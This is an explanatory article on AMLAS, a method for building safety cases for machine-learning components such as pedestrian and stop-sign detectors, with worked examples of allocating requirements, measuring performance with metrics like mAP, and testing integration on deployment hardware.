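# Integrating machine-learning components in safety cases: AMLAS and related methods

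## What is AMLAS, and where does integration come in?

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for arguing, with evidence, that a machine-learning part of a larger product is safe enough to use there. The part might be the pedestrian detector in a car, or software that reads X-rays for signs of cancer. Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli wrote the method at the University of York. They have published two accounts of it, which differ in places. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives step-by-step instructions for engineers. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, uses a road-sign detector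 as the worked example and revises the account of the last stage.

### Safety cases and how engineers draw them

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a car moving at speed towards a crossing with people on it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It applies only to that use and environment, so a safety case for a car on dry motorways does not show that the same car is safe on icy village streets. Engineers in aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power wrote safety cases long before machine learning arrived, and some industries' standards require them.

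Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A small example about a car's pedestrian detector needs only three boxes:

- a goal, which is the claim: "The detector finds people at crossings in time for the car to stop."
- a context, attached to the side of the goal: "City streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h."
- a solution, underneath the goal, which in this notation means the evidence: "Report on the crossing tests."

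A "supported by" arrow runs from the goal down to the evidence, and an "in context of" arrow runs from the goal to its context.

In a real argument, one report is seldom enough to support such a broad claim. An engineer would break the goal into smaller goals (one for low sun, one for children, one for people half hidden by parked vans) and add a strategy box to explain the division. An assumption box, marked A, might state that the camera lens is clean. A justification box, marked J, would explain why the engineer thinks these are the conditions that matter.

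Much of this structure is the same from one product to the next, so safety engineers write argument patterns, which are reusable GSN diagrams with blanks in curly brackets. The first box of the first AMLAS pattern reads "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment" in both accounts. For their road-sign example, Paterson and colleagues fill the blank with "The object detection component". They also warn that reusing an argument can be dangerous when it does not fit the new product. A pattern reduces that danger by marking the parts the engineer must fill in for each product, but nothing in the notation ensures that what the engineer writes is true.

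### Model, component, system

The pedestrian detector illustrates the difference between an ML model, an ML component and a system. The ML model is the trained mathematical function, a neural network that takes in a camera image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian". The ML component is that network together with the hardware and software it runs on, including the car's onboard computer and the code that feeds images to the network and passes on the boxes. The system is the whole car, with its cameras, its tracking and planning software, its brakes, and a driver if there is one.

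The definitions of model and component come from the 2021 guidance, which sometimes uses the terms inconsistently. Stage 2 of the method concerns only the model, yet Hawkins and colleagues begin their sample requirements for that stage with "The ML component shall". Readers of either account have to check whether a sentence is about the model or the component, because the evidence about a model can be excellent even when the component around it is too slow to be useful.

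### The six stages

Both accounts divide the work into the same six stages. What follows is the 2021 version, in which the stages contain seventeen numbered activities.

1. Scoping. Engineers start from the system safety requirements, which come out of a hazard analysis of the whole product, and decide what share of them falls on the ML component. The result is a list of allocated safety requirements in plain terms that would apply whatever technology did the job.
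2. Requirements. Safety engineers and ML developers restate that list as measurable targets for the model. Some targets concern performance, such as accuracy, and others concern robustness, meaning how well performance holds up under changes in lighting, weather or a person's pose. Domain experts or simulations then check that the targets still capture the original intent.
3. Data. The team specifies what the data must contain and assembles three separate sets: development data, internal test data, and verification data that the developers never see. A log records the choices made along the way.
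4. Learning. Developers train a number of candidate models, try them on the internal test data and select one. They hand over the model, its test results and a record of their decisions.
5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on the verification data, or prove properties of it mathematically, with at least one such check for every ML safety requirement. This produces a set of results for each requirement.
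6. Deployment. Developers build the model into the target system and test it there. This is the integration stage, and its products are the integration test results, a log of erroneous behaviour and the last piece of the argument.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in that stage's argument pattern with what it has just produced. The completed arguments together form the safety case for the ML component.

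The AMLAS stages do not always run in numerical order. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a team whose model does worse than expected in internal testing, and whose error analysis shows that the model fails more often on images with bright sunlight. The team may then have to return to Stage 3 and collect more such images. After a failure in verification, a team may have to go back further, to the requirements. The developers must not see the verification data, because they could then train a model that gets those particular images right and still fails on others like them. They should instead be told which condition caused trouble, such as glare.

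The authors wrote the method mainly for offline supervised learning. In supervised learning, developers start from a set of pairs

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)

in which each x is an input, such as an image, and each y is the correct answer for it. They assume that some unknown function f links the two, and they look for a function h that comes close to f, adjusting the parameters of h until a measure of its errors, the loss, is small. The hard part is getting h to work on inputs outside the set, and the space of inputs is enormous: one high-definition video frame holds just over six million numbers. "Offline" means that learning stops before the product goes into use, so the model on the road is the one that the engineers verified.

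Stages 3 to 5 depend on both features, because a tester needs known right answers to count errors and a model that stays the same after testing. Hawkins and colleagues think the guidance, particularly on requirements and data, may also be useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Paterson and colleagues say in a footnote that they are primarily concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, rather than generative AI such as large language models.

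### Status and versions

AMLAS is guidance, and it is mandatory only if a customer, regulator or employer requires it. The 2021 document uses "shall" for its required elements, as a standard would, but its front page disclaims responsibility for any loss from its use. Hawkins and colleagues tell readers to use it alongside existing standards and guidelines, such as the aerospace practice document ARP4754A, because AMLAS covers only the ML component.

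Paterson first presented the process at a workshop in New York in February 2020. The guidance came out a year later, on 4 February 2021, according to University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). Experts from industry and academia had reviewed it by then, but the case studies meant to evaluate it still lay ahead. (York's current web page for the method puts the launch in 2022, which fits the release of a supporting software tool better than that of the guidance.)

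The University of York does not appear to have issued a revised AMLAS guidance document since the 2025 article, so anyone who wants the revised integration stage has to read the article, although York's website still points engineers to the guidance. Version 1.1 of the guidance existed by May 2022, the date of University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022), which follows that version and accompanies an add-in for Microsoft Visio. In August 2026 the method's home page, Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, still offered the 2022 tool and mentioned no new edition. The link to the PDF on the Centre's *Download AMLAS* page has no version number. York has updated SACE, its companion method for whole autonomous systems, and *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander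 and colleagues, 2026) leaves machine-learning components to AMLAS.

### Why integration has a stage of its own

Stages 3 to 5 yield evidence about how a model behaves on data, but harm comes from a system operating in an environment. The first AMLAS pattern reflects this difference in the strategy box below its top claim, which splits the argument into two branches, one for the development of the ML component and one for its deployment.

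The 2021 guidance links a machine-learning failure to a hazard through a simplified linear chain of events, adapted from DO-178C, the aerospace guidance on software. For the pedestrian detector, the chain might begin when the model fails to mark a woman stepping off the kerb. The component then passes on a list of objects that omits her, so the planning software has nothing in the car's path and does not brake. The car is now travelling at speed towards an occupied crossing, which is the hazard. If nobody intervenes, the car hits her, resulting in harm.

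Stages 3 to 5 cover only the first link of this chain, and the later links can make the outcome better or worse. Tracking software may still have a record of the woman from an earlier image, a radar may detect her, or a driver may brake. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a backup without machine learning can reduce the burden on the ML component. They also want engineers to consider the human role, including automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. False detections can also cause harm, and Paterson and colleagues point out that a car that stops for a nonexistent sign may be hit from behind, so making the detector more sensitive is not automatically safer.

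A test on single images also leaves out time. A moving car gets many images of the same person, and Paterson and colleagues note that the number of correct detections it needs depends on the frame rate and on how the decision software combines the detections. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in one image out of twenty. If the misses are scattered, the tracking software can bridge each gap within a fraction of a second. If they all fall on one pedestrian in twenty, perhaps people in dark coats at dusk, the car never detects those people. The miss rate is 5 per cent in both cases (assuming each person appears in the same number of images), so a test report that gives only the rate does not distinguish between them.

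Then there is the hardware. A requirement that the detector report a pedestrian within a fixed time depends on the processor as much as on the network. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a team can test such a requirement properly only on the integrated component. (Their text sends the reader to Stage 5 for this, which looks like a slip, since integration testing is in Stage 6.)

The data may also come from a system slightly different from the final product. One of their examples is video from an experimental version of a vehicle. The team assumes that differences in how the experimental and production vehicles move do not affect the images. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the production vehicle, so more video from the experimental one cannot confirm it.

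Stage 6 tests the model after it is integrated into the system, but the AMLAS argument still does not show that the car is safe. Its top claim remains that the component satisfies the requirements allocated to it, with the assumption, labelled A1.1, that the system safety process identified those requirements. Hawkins and colleagues put the support for that assumption in the safety case for the overall system. If the hazard analysis overlooked people in wheelchairs, a detector could pass all six stages and still fail to find them, because no requirement mentioned them.

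## How does a system hazard become a requirement on a model?

In both accounts of AMLAS, engineers start from a system safety requirement and, in Stage 1, allocate part of it to the ML component. In Stage 2, they restate that part as an ML safety requirement, which a tester can check by measuring the model itself.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, developed the pedestrian example later used in the 2021 guidance. They began with the requirement that the car must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They then allocated part of this requirement to the object detector, which must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. Two further requirements specify that the detector may miss a person in no more than one frame in five and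 must place each person within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

The reasons behind these numbers vary in strength. The one-in-five figure follows from the design of the car: the camera delivers 30 images a second, the onboard computer may be too slow to find every object in every image, and the next piece of software ignores a change that lasts a single frame. The 50 centimetres is a judgement about how much margin is enough. The 50 metres is the expected distance for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h on a damp road, slowing by about 20 km/h each second.

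That last calculation looks wrong. At the stated rate the car stops in three seconds, averaging 30 km/h while braking, so it covers only about 25 metres. It would cover 50 if it did not slow down. The difference may be an unstated allowance for reaction time. If it is a mistake, it errs on the safe side, and readers can find it because the paper includes the reasoning.

In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues continue the example in Stage 2, where the detector must place a feature within 5 pixels of its actual position and identify the presence of people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Even converting centimetres to pixels needs care, because one pixel covers five times as much width at 50 metres as at 10.

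### How the rest of the system changes the allocation

Engineers can set less demanding requirements for a model if another part of the system will catch its errors. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) describe this as a common approach for automated cars, using several kinds of sensor in parallel and checking the results for plausibility. They add that this approach needs many more components.

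A second sensor does not always provide a backup, however. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. A radar detects objects on a collision course, and the camera model must recognise pedestrians among those less than four seconds from impact. SMIRK brakes only if the radar detects an object and the model recognises it as a pedestrian. The model can therefore reduce false alarms by rejecting what the radar reports. It cannot compensate for a pedestrian the radar misses, and the requirement on the model does not cover that case.

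A human driver can also do more about one kind of error than the other. Borg and colleagues' hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. It rated needless braking as less severe, though possibly fatal, with very low controllability, since the driver has no chance to counteract it. Their targets for the model fit this difference, allowing at most 7 per cent missed pedestrians within 50 metres but at most 0.1 per cent false detections per image within 80 metres. If a manufacturer put the same model in a car without a driver, the 7 per cent target would need a new justification.

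The operating environment also has to be defined. Gauerhof and colleagues limited their car to UK roads in daylight and assumed that people cross only at the crossing. Outside these conditions the car must switch to a fail-safe or manual mode, and the vehicle's own safety case has to cover that switch. In medicine the environment includes a hospital's routines. Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria.

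### Three requirements for a stop sign

Paterson and colleagues work through a different case in the 2025 article. The car must obey traffic signs, and for a stop sign this means recognising it early enough to come safely to a halt. They reason in four steps:

1. Decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Divide by the number of stop signs the car should meet in 1,000 miles. If one miss were tolerable and the car met 200 signs (both figures are invented here), it could miss one sign in 200.
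3. Work out, from the frame rate and the decision software, how many frames must contain a correct detection for the car to respond to a sign.
4. Set the distance by which detection must happen, from the car's maximum speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road.

The result is three allocated safety requirements:

- SR1: the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
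- SR2: the probability that it identifies a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is less than 1 per cent in each frame.
- SR3: it detects stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR3 matters because a sign may apply to only some of the traffic. If a car on a motorway mistakenly locates an exit road's stop sign in its own lane, it might brake abruptly in front of fast traffic.

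The article gives no figures for the first two steps, so a reader cannot recalculate the 95 per cent. That is acceptable in an illustration, but in a real safety case the full calculation would be the first thing to ask for, along with evidence about whether missed frames occur singly or in runs. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues had already criticised York's earlier work on this point in *The missing link* (2021). They found the pedestrian example of Gauerhof and colleagues compelling, but thought it offered no general approach for connecting system requirements to component requirements. The stop-sign example does not offer one either, and Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

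### From three requirements to one score

In Stage 2 of the 2025 article, a single performance requirement, MLR1, replaces all three. It requires the model to detect stop signs with a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

The definition of mean average precision takes a few steps. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a confidence score. To judge a box, testers compare it with the box that a human labeller drew, using the intersection over union:

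IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ total area that they cover together

An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. Testers count a box as correct if its label is right and its IoU reaches a chosen limit, often 0.5. They then compute two fractions:

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all real objects

If the testers accept boxes with lower confidence scores, recall rises and precision usually falls. Plotting precision p against recall r gives a curve, and the average precision is the area under it:

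AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes. If stop signs are the only class, mAP equals the AP for stop signs, unless the testers also average over several IoU limits. MLR1 does not include an IoU limit, so a team would have to add one.

Paterson and colleagues choose mAP because it combines recall, precision and positional accuracy, which correspond roughly to SR1, SR2 and SR3. A model can still reach an mAP of 0.90 and fail any one of these requirements.

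SR1 is the easiest to violate. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 90 of every 100 frames that contain one, with no false alarms, and gives no detection at any confidence level in the other ten. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and 0 beyond it, so the area under the precision-recall curve is exactly 0.90. The model meets MLR1 but fails SR1, which requires detection in 95 per cent of frames.

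For SR2, suppose the test set has 1,000 frames with one stop sign each and 1,000 with none. A detector finds 960 of the signs and reports 30 signs in the empty frames, with a similar spread of confidence scores for both. Its precision is about 0.97 along the whole curve and its recall reaches 0.96, so its AP is about 0.93. That satisfies MLR1, but the detector reports a nonexistent sign in 3 per cent of the empty frames, three times the limit in SR2. If the testers add 8,000 empty frames and the false alarms continue at the same rate, the same detector's AP falls to about 0.75, because AP, unlike the rate in SR2, depends on how many empty frames the test set includes.

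SR3 is a limit in metres, while IoU measures overlap in an image. For a sign 75 centimetres wide and an IoU limit of 0.5, a box 30 centimetres too far to the left has an IoU of about 0.43 and counts as a miss, although 30 centimetres is well within SR3. A box in the right place but 10 per cent too large in height and width has an IoU of about 0.83 and counts as correct. If the car judges distance by the apparent size of the sign, the second box would make it place a sign 80 metres away at about 73 metres, an error of 7 metres.

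Paterson and colleagues accept that a team must justify the 0.90 by showing that the model satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3. They write that, to do this, the team has to calculate real distances from the development images and show that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates SR3. This implication is backwards, because it would show that the mAP requirement is no stricter than SR3. Safety depends on the converse, that any position error large enough to violate SR3 also violates the mAP requirement. The first box above is a counterexample to the printed implication, and the second to its converse.

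An average also gives every error the same weight. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph. Salay and colleagues note that missing a vehicle may be hazardous if it is close to the car but harmless if it is far away. They therefore define dangerous errors as patterns within a driving scenario, such as a run of frames in which the detector misses an oncoming car while the car it is fitted to waits to turn left.

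In the 2021 AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn that a system can meet its acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways if its developers rely too much on a single measure. In the 2025 article, Paterson and colleagues write that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance, a page or two before they propose MLR1. The simplest remedy is to keep the requirements separate, since testers can count missed signs and false alarms directly. Paterson and colleagues return to SR1 and SR2 in Stage 4, where the developers compare candidate models on each.

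Borg and colleagues kept their targets separate from the start. Besides the limits on missed and false detections, they required 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres and positions accurate to within 50 centimetres. To limit runs of misses, they also required that, in 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, the model miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. They took the 93 per cent from the example in the 2021 guidance and adapted other targets from Gauerhof and colleagues, so numbers first given as illustrations now appear in a completed safety case for a different system.

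MLR2, the requirement on robustness, extends MLR1 to a range of conditions. Domain experts help to set the bounds.

| Feature | Settings in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of sign obscured | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to sign | none, minor, severe |

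These are 21 settings if the testers vary one feature at a time and 1,728 if they combine them all, and MLR2 does not specify which it means. It also allows a single average over all conditions, which could stay above 0.90 while the model failed in thick fog at night. A team that adopts this requirement would do better to set a minimum for each condition and for the combinations that worry the experts most.

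### Checking the translation

Both accounts describe two ways, expert review and simulation, to validate the ML safety requirements against their original intent. The team can use either before it has a model to test.

Borg and colleagues reviewed the document with a Fagan inspection, a formal procedure from software engineering. The lead authors explained the document to the reviewers and assigned each a perspective to inspect it from, based on their expertise. Each reviewer then read it alone and noted problems, and two weeks later they met to compare findings. The authors revised the text, and the reviewers who had raised a problem checked that the revision had solved it.

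The separate readings also allowed an estimate of how many problems remained unfound, using a method that biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The two have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find, and it leaves out any hazard that none of them would recognise. All the reviewers worked in automotive research and development at the co-authors' own organisations.

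For the second route, engineers build a simulated system whose ML component obeys the requirements and run it through a set of scenarios. For SR1, they might replace the detector with a stand-in that knows where every sign is but is set to miss signs in 5 per cent of frames. If the simulated car still runs through stop signs, the requirement is too weak, and the team learns this before training anything. Choosing which frames to miss is difficult because SR1 allows both scattered misses and long runs of misses. A simulation with random misses can make the requirement look adequate, even though a model with clustered misses could satisfy it and still be dangerous.

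### The semantic gap

Machine learning is harder to validate than most software because people struggle to write down what a perception system should do. Burton and colleagues call the difference between the implicit intentions for a system and its explicit specification the semantic gap. They attribute the gap to a complex and changing environment, the complexity of the system itself, and the delegation to the system of decisions that used to depend on human judgement.

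A human driver judges who is about to step onto a crossing from how people stand, walk and look. In the pedestrian example, Gauerhof and colleagues replaced that judgement with the rule that anyone within one metre of the crossing intends to cross. The rule is measurable and, as they say, conservative, since the car will sometimes stop for people who are only waiting there. But they also assume that anyone further away will not cross before the car arrives, which may be false for someone running for a bus.

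Burton and colleagues argue that training a model on examples instead of writing the rule only moves the difficulty, since someone must then show that the model learned what was intended. Hawkins and colleagues add that examples are a poor substitute for explicit requirements when events are rare, as accidents are. They also note that drivers and doctors have always interpreted vague standards such as "acceptable risk" case by case, whereas a team building a model has to choose a number at the design stage.

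The 2021 guidance also requires developers to pass findings about the model back to the system level. They must analyse the model's outputs in detail and report any new kind of failure to the people who assess the whole system, who may then change a hazard's risk rating. If the team discovers an unstated assumption, such as that a camera never drops out, it must record the assumption in the description of the environment or turn it into an additional safety requirement.

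Some allocated requirements never become requirements on the model, or do so only in part. Response time is the clearest case because it depends on the processor. Borg and colleagues required their pedestrian recognition component to process at least 10 frames a second in the simulator, but its speed would have to be measured again on a car's own computer. The Stage 2 argument pattern in the 2021 guidance has a justification box, J2.1, where the team must state which allocated requirements it could not fully specify for the model. Hawkins and colleagues assign these requirements to the system safety process.

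## What does the integration stage ask developers to do and test?

By the end of Stage 5, a model has met its requirements on verification data, possibly on a computer very different from the one in the product. In Stage 6, the team installs the model in the product and tests it there. The two accounts of AMLAS both number the activities and give each artefact (a document that a team uses or produces) a code of one or two letters, but they divide the work differently and use the same labels for different things.

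| Label | 2021 guidance | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Activity 15 | Integrate the model | Capture deployment assumptions |
| Activity 16 | Test the integration | Validate the deployment platform |
| Activity 17 | Complete the argument | Test the integration |
| Activity 18 | (none) | Complete the argument |
| DD | Erroneous behaviour log | Deployment assumptions log |
| EE | Operational scenarios | Deployment platform specification |
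| FF | Integration testing results | Deployment validation report |
| GG | Argument pattern | Integration test plan |
| HH | Completed argument | Integration testing results |
| II | (none) | Argument pattern |
| JJ | (none) | Completed argument |

A reference to "Activity 16" or "artefact FF" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the account. The 2021 guidance also mislabels the test results as W instead of FF in one sentence of Activity 16. Its paragraph introducing Activity 17 is left over from Stage 5 and contains an instruction to produce a verification argument. The list of inputs and outputs at the start of the stage is correct.

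### Integrating the model in the 2021 guidance

In Activity 15, the team installs the model on the computer it will run on, builds that computer into a subsystem, and builds the subsystem into the final product. The team also connects the model's inputs to the sensors and its outputs to the rest of the system.

Hawkins and colleagues require the team to check its assumptions about the hardware at this stage. A large neural network may score well in development but need more computing power than the product has. The team may then have to build a smaller model and verify that one too. If images arrive over an external network, delays there may also make the component respond too late, even if the model is fast.

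In the rest of Activity 15, the team mainly has to design the system so that it stays acceptably safe when the model makes predictable errors. The team lists these errors in the erroneous behaviour log, based on internal testing and verification, and adds to the list after integration testing. The log also covers bad inputs, which can come from noise in other components, a complex environment or a deliberate attack.

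The system can compensate for such errors. For example, if a pedestrian briefly disappears behind another object, the software can ignore the gap, because people do not vanish. Similarly, if a detector has to reach 80 per cent accuracy but cannot do so on every frame, the system can accept the majority result from a series of consecutive frames.

The benefit of the vote is easy to calculate if errors in different frames are independent. With n frames (n odd) and a probability p that any one frame is right, the probability that the majority is right is

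P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2

For p = 0.8, this gives about 94 per cent with five frames and 98 per cent with nine. But the model can miss the same pedestrian in several consecutive frames, and if the errors coincide completely, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single frame. Voting also takes time. At 30 frames a second, nine frames take about 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres. Integration tests can measure how much voting helps if the team records the result for each pedestrian frame by frame.

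### Which requirements the 2021 tests check

In Activity 16, the team runs the system through a set of operational scenarios and compares its behaviour with the safety requirements. A scenario is an imagined sequence of events in which the product interacts with its surroundings and users, such as a car changing lanes on a motorway or stopping at a red light. For software that diagnoses retinal disease, the scenarios can follow clinical pathways, the routes patients take through tests and treatment.

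Hawkins and colleagues are inconsistent about which safety requirements they mean. In Activity 16 it is the system safety requirements. In the top claim of the stage's argument it is the requirements allocated to the ML component, and in the stage's third objective it is the ML safety requirements. For the pedestrian detector, each of these needs a different test:

- The car must stop if someone is crossing. To test this, engineers drive the car (or a simulated one) towards a crossing and see whether it stops.
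- The detector must identify pedestrians when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers record the detector's output in the moving car and compare it with an independent record of where people were.
- The model must reach an accuracy of 0.93. Engineers run labelled images through the installed model and count the errors.

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the others. The car may stop because its radar found a person the detector missed, and a highly accurate detector does not help if the braking software does not use its output. A careful team would run all three tests and report the results separately.

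### Test methods and their limits

Hawkins and colleagues want teams to test the actual product, or at least its real hardware, wherever possible, because those results are closest to what will happen in use. They accept that this is often impractical and allow teams to combine several methods.

Simulating both the product and its surroundings in software lets engineers repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without risk, but they must show that the simulator represents the actual operating environment. The guidance gives the example of a robot that maps a building while working out its own position. A robot simulated in Gazebo, a common robotics simulator, can produce very different results from a physical one. One reason is that simulators often neglect sensor noise, such as the reflections that confuse lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Friction that changes as parts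 wear is also hard to simulate.

Stage 6 of the guidance gives no procedure for showing that a simulator is good enough. One approach is to run some of the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and compare the individual errors, because overall error rates can match by coincidence. For example, a detector might miss 4 per cent of pedestrians at dusk in both, but miss people in dark coats on the real road and people near lamp posts in the simulator.

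In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect real hardware to a simulated world. The car's own computer might run the detector on simulated images and send back braking commands, which the simulator carries out. This tests the real processor and code before a complete vehicle exists. What else it tests depends on which other parts are real. If the images go straight into the computer, for example, the test does not cover the camera.

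In a shadow deployment, the new system receives live data from real roads and weather while an established system stays in control, and nothing acts on the new system's output. If the new system would have braked two seconds before the human driver did, the recording cannot show whether the car behind would have stopped in time, and all the later images come from a drive in which the car did not brake early. Shadow deployment therefore provides better evidence about detection than about driving.

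Supervised trials let the system influence decisions under human control. In the guidance's example, a hospital tries retinal diagnosis software for six months while clinicians make every decision and can override the software. If a clinician accepts a wrong diagnosis, the trial counts it as agreement unless someone later checks the case independently. The results also depend on the supervision, so they would not justify letting the software work alone.

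Test tracks serve a similar purpose for vehicles. In another of the guidance's examples, experienced drivers test and tune an automated lane-following system on a track before it goes on public roads. If engineers adjust the model between runs, the results of earlier runs are evidence about a different model. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to repeat Stage 6 whenever they update the component in the system, and a change made at the track needs the same care. Expert drivers may also correct mistakes that an ordinary driver would not notice in time.

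Developers also test execution time to check whether the answer arrives soon enough. The worst-case execution time is the longest that a program can take on its hardware. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle control loop that must stay within its time limit in every scenario. If the camera delivers 30 images a second and the computer must finish each one before the next arrives, it has about 33 milliseconds per image. The average could be 25 milliseconds even if one image in a hundred took 60 and missed the limit.

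The longest time measured in a test is a lower bound on the true worst case. A typical network does much the same arithmetic for every image, but the code that merges overlapping boxes takes longer on images of crowded streets. Other programs may also compete for the processor. Timing tests should therefore include crowded scenes, with all the product's other software running.

Neither account of Stage 6 specifies how many tests are enough. For a simple pass-or-fail test, statistics gives a rough answer. If a car misses each stop sign with probability q, the probability that it passes n signs without a miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that q is below 1 in 200, the team needs

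(1 − 1/200)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires n of about 600. If the car meets 200 signs in every 1,000 miles (an invented figure), that is 3,000 miles without a single miss. One miss raises the number of signs needed to about 950. The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent, so driving past the same sign 600 times would not do. The result holds only for the mix of roads and weather in the test.

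### The four activities in the 2025 article

Paterson and colleagues focus Stage 6 on the differences between the platform where developers built the model and the platform where it will run.

In Activity 15, the team uses the system description from Stage 1 to log its deployment assumptions. These cover the computer that will run the model, the types of sensor, the supporting software libraries and the inputs expected in use. The expected inputs matter mainly for monitoring.

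In Activity 16, the team compares the real platform with the log. If something differs, the team must show that the change does not compromise the system safety requirements. For example, the article says that a newer version of a software library needs enough evidence of backwards compatibility. In ordinary software, that usually means old programs still run, but a detector needs more. A new library version might shrink camera images by a slightly different method without breaking any program, but the detector could do worse because the images no longer look like its training data.

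In Activity 17, the team writes a test plan that lists the tests and their expected outcomes and explains why the tests are sufficient. It then runs the tests and records the results. Writing down the expected outcomes first makes it harder to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. The 2021 guidance has no separate test plan among its artefacts. In Activity 18, the team completes the argument.

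The 2025 list of artefacts omits the operational scenarios and the erroneous behaviour log. Paterson and colleagues still expect the wider system to recover from model errors, but they discuss this under monitoring. A team using the article could sensibly keep the log anyway, because the engineers who design the braking and tracking software need to know how the detector tends to fail.

### Compressing the stop-sign detector

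The 2025 article illustrates the new activities with a stop-sign example. The team checks the car's onboard computer and finds it identical to the one in the log. The software differs because the developers trained the model with TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, while the onboard computer needs the lighter TensorFlow Lite. A compiler prepares the model by quantising its weights, which means storing the numbers learned in training with less precision.

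Paterson and colleagues do not give figures for the compression. In a common form of quantisation, 8-bit whole numbers replace 32-bit numbers, so the weights take up a quarter of the memory. If M is the size of the largest weight in a layer, the compiler sets a step s and rounds each weight w to a whole number of steps q:

s = M ÷ 127

q = w ÷ s, rounded to the nearest whole number

The device then calculates with s × q in place of w. If M is 1, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38 steps, or about 0.2992. No weight in that layer changes by more than about 0.004, but the small errors accumulate as the image passes through the network. The network will usually give the same result as before on clear images, but it may no longer detect a faint sign in fog.

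Paterson and colleagues therefore have the team rerun the verification activities on the deployment hardware. The example is illustrative, so the article reports no results. If the model's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 0.93 to 0.91, for instance, it would still meet MLR1, which requires an mAP of at least 0.90.

The rerun is meant to show that the compressed model can still satisfy the three allocated requirements, SR1 to SR3, which cover missed signs, false detections and position. An mAP of 0.90 does not guarantee that the model meets any of them.

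Compression can widen this gap. A car normally acts only on detections above a fixed confidence threshold, say 0.5. If quantisation lowers every score by 0.05, the mAP stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, but the car now ignores every sign that used to score between 0.50 and 0.55. To catch this, the team has to count missed signs and false alarms on the device at the threshold the car will use.

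A mathematical proof about a network's original weights does not automatically cover the rounded weights in the compressed version. In Stage 5 of the example, the team uses DeepCert, a method for verifying how much of a condition such as fog a network can tolerate before it misclassifies an image. In the article's illustration, the detector meets MLR1 up to a fog level of 0.5. To apply that result to the compressed network, the team would have to repeat the analysis on it or prove that the difference in weights does not matter. Running more test images on the device would not replace the proof.

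If the rerun succeeds, the team knows that the compressed model still meets its metrics on those images and that hardware, but not whether the car stops. If the test images come from storage, the test does not cover the camera, the tracking software or the brakes. The car could fail to stop even if the detector found every sign in the test. For example, the decision software might discard any detection more than 100 milliseconds old while the onboard computer takes 120 milliseconds per image, so every detection would arrive too late to be used. Paterson and colleagues do not mention execution time in their account of Stage 6, so the team would have to add it to the test plan.

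### Where the test of the whole vehicle went

Testing the car itself would expose that failure, but the 2021 guidance and the 2025 article differ on whether such testing belongs in AMLAS. Activity 16 of the 2021 guidance tests the system against the system's safety requirements. In the 2025 article, Paterson and colleagues put system-level testing and safety assessment outside the scope of AMLAS and refer readers to other York work, including SACE. The current version of SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, covers verification of the whole system and its subsystems.

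Their reason is that these tasks are common to any safety-related component, whether or not it uses machine learning. This division of labour is fair, because a car maker has to test its brakes whatever software detects the signs, and a company that supplies only the detector may never have access to the finished car. But an ML component's errors can have effects that depend on the rest of the car, as in the timing example, and the supplier and the car maker may both miss these effects if each expects the other to look for them.

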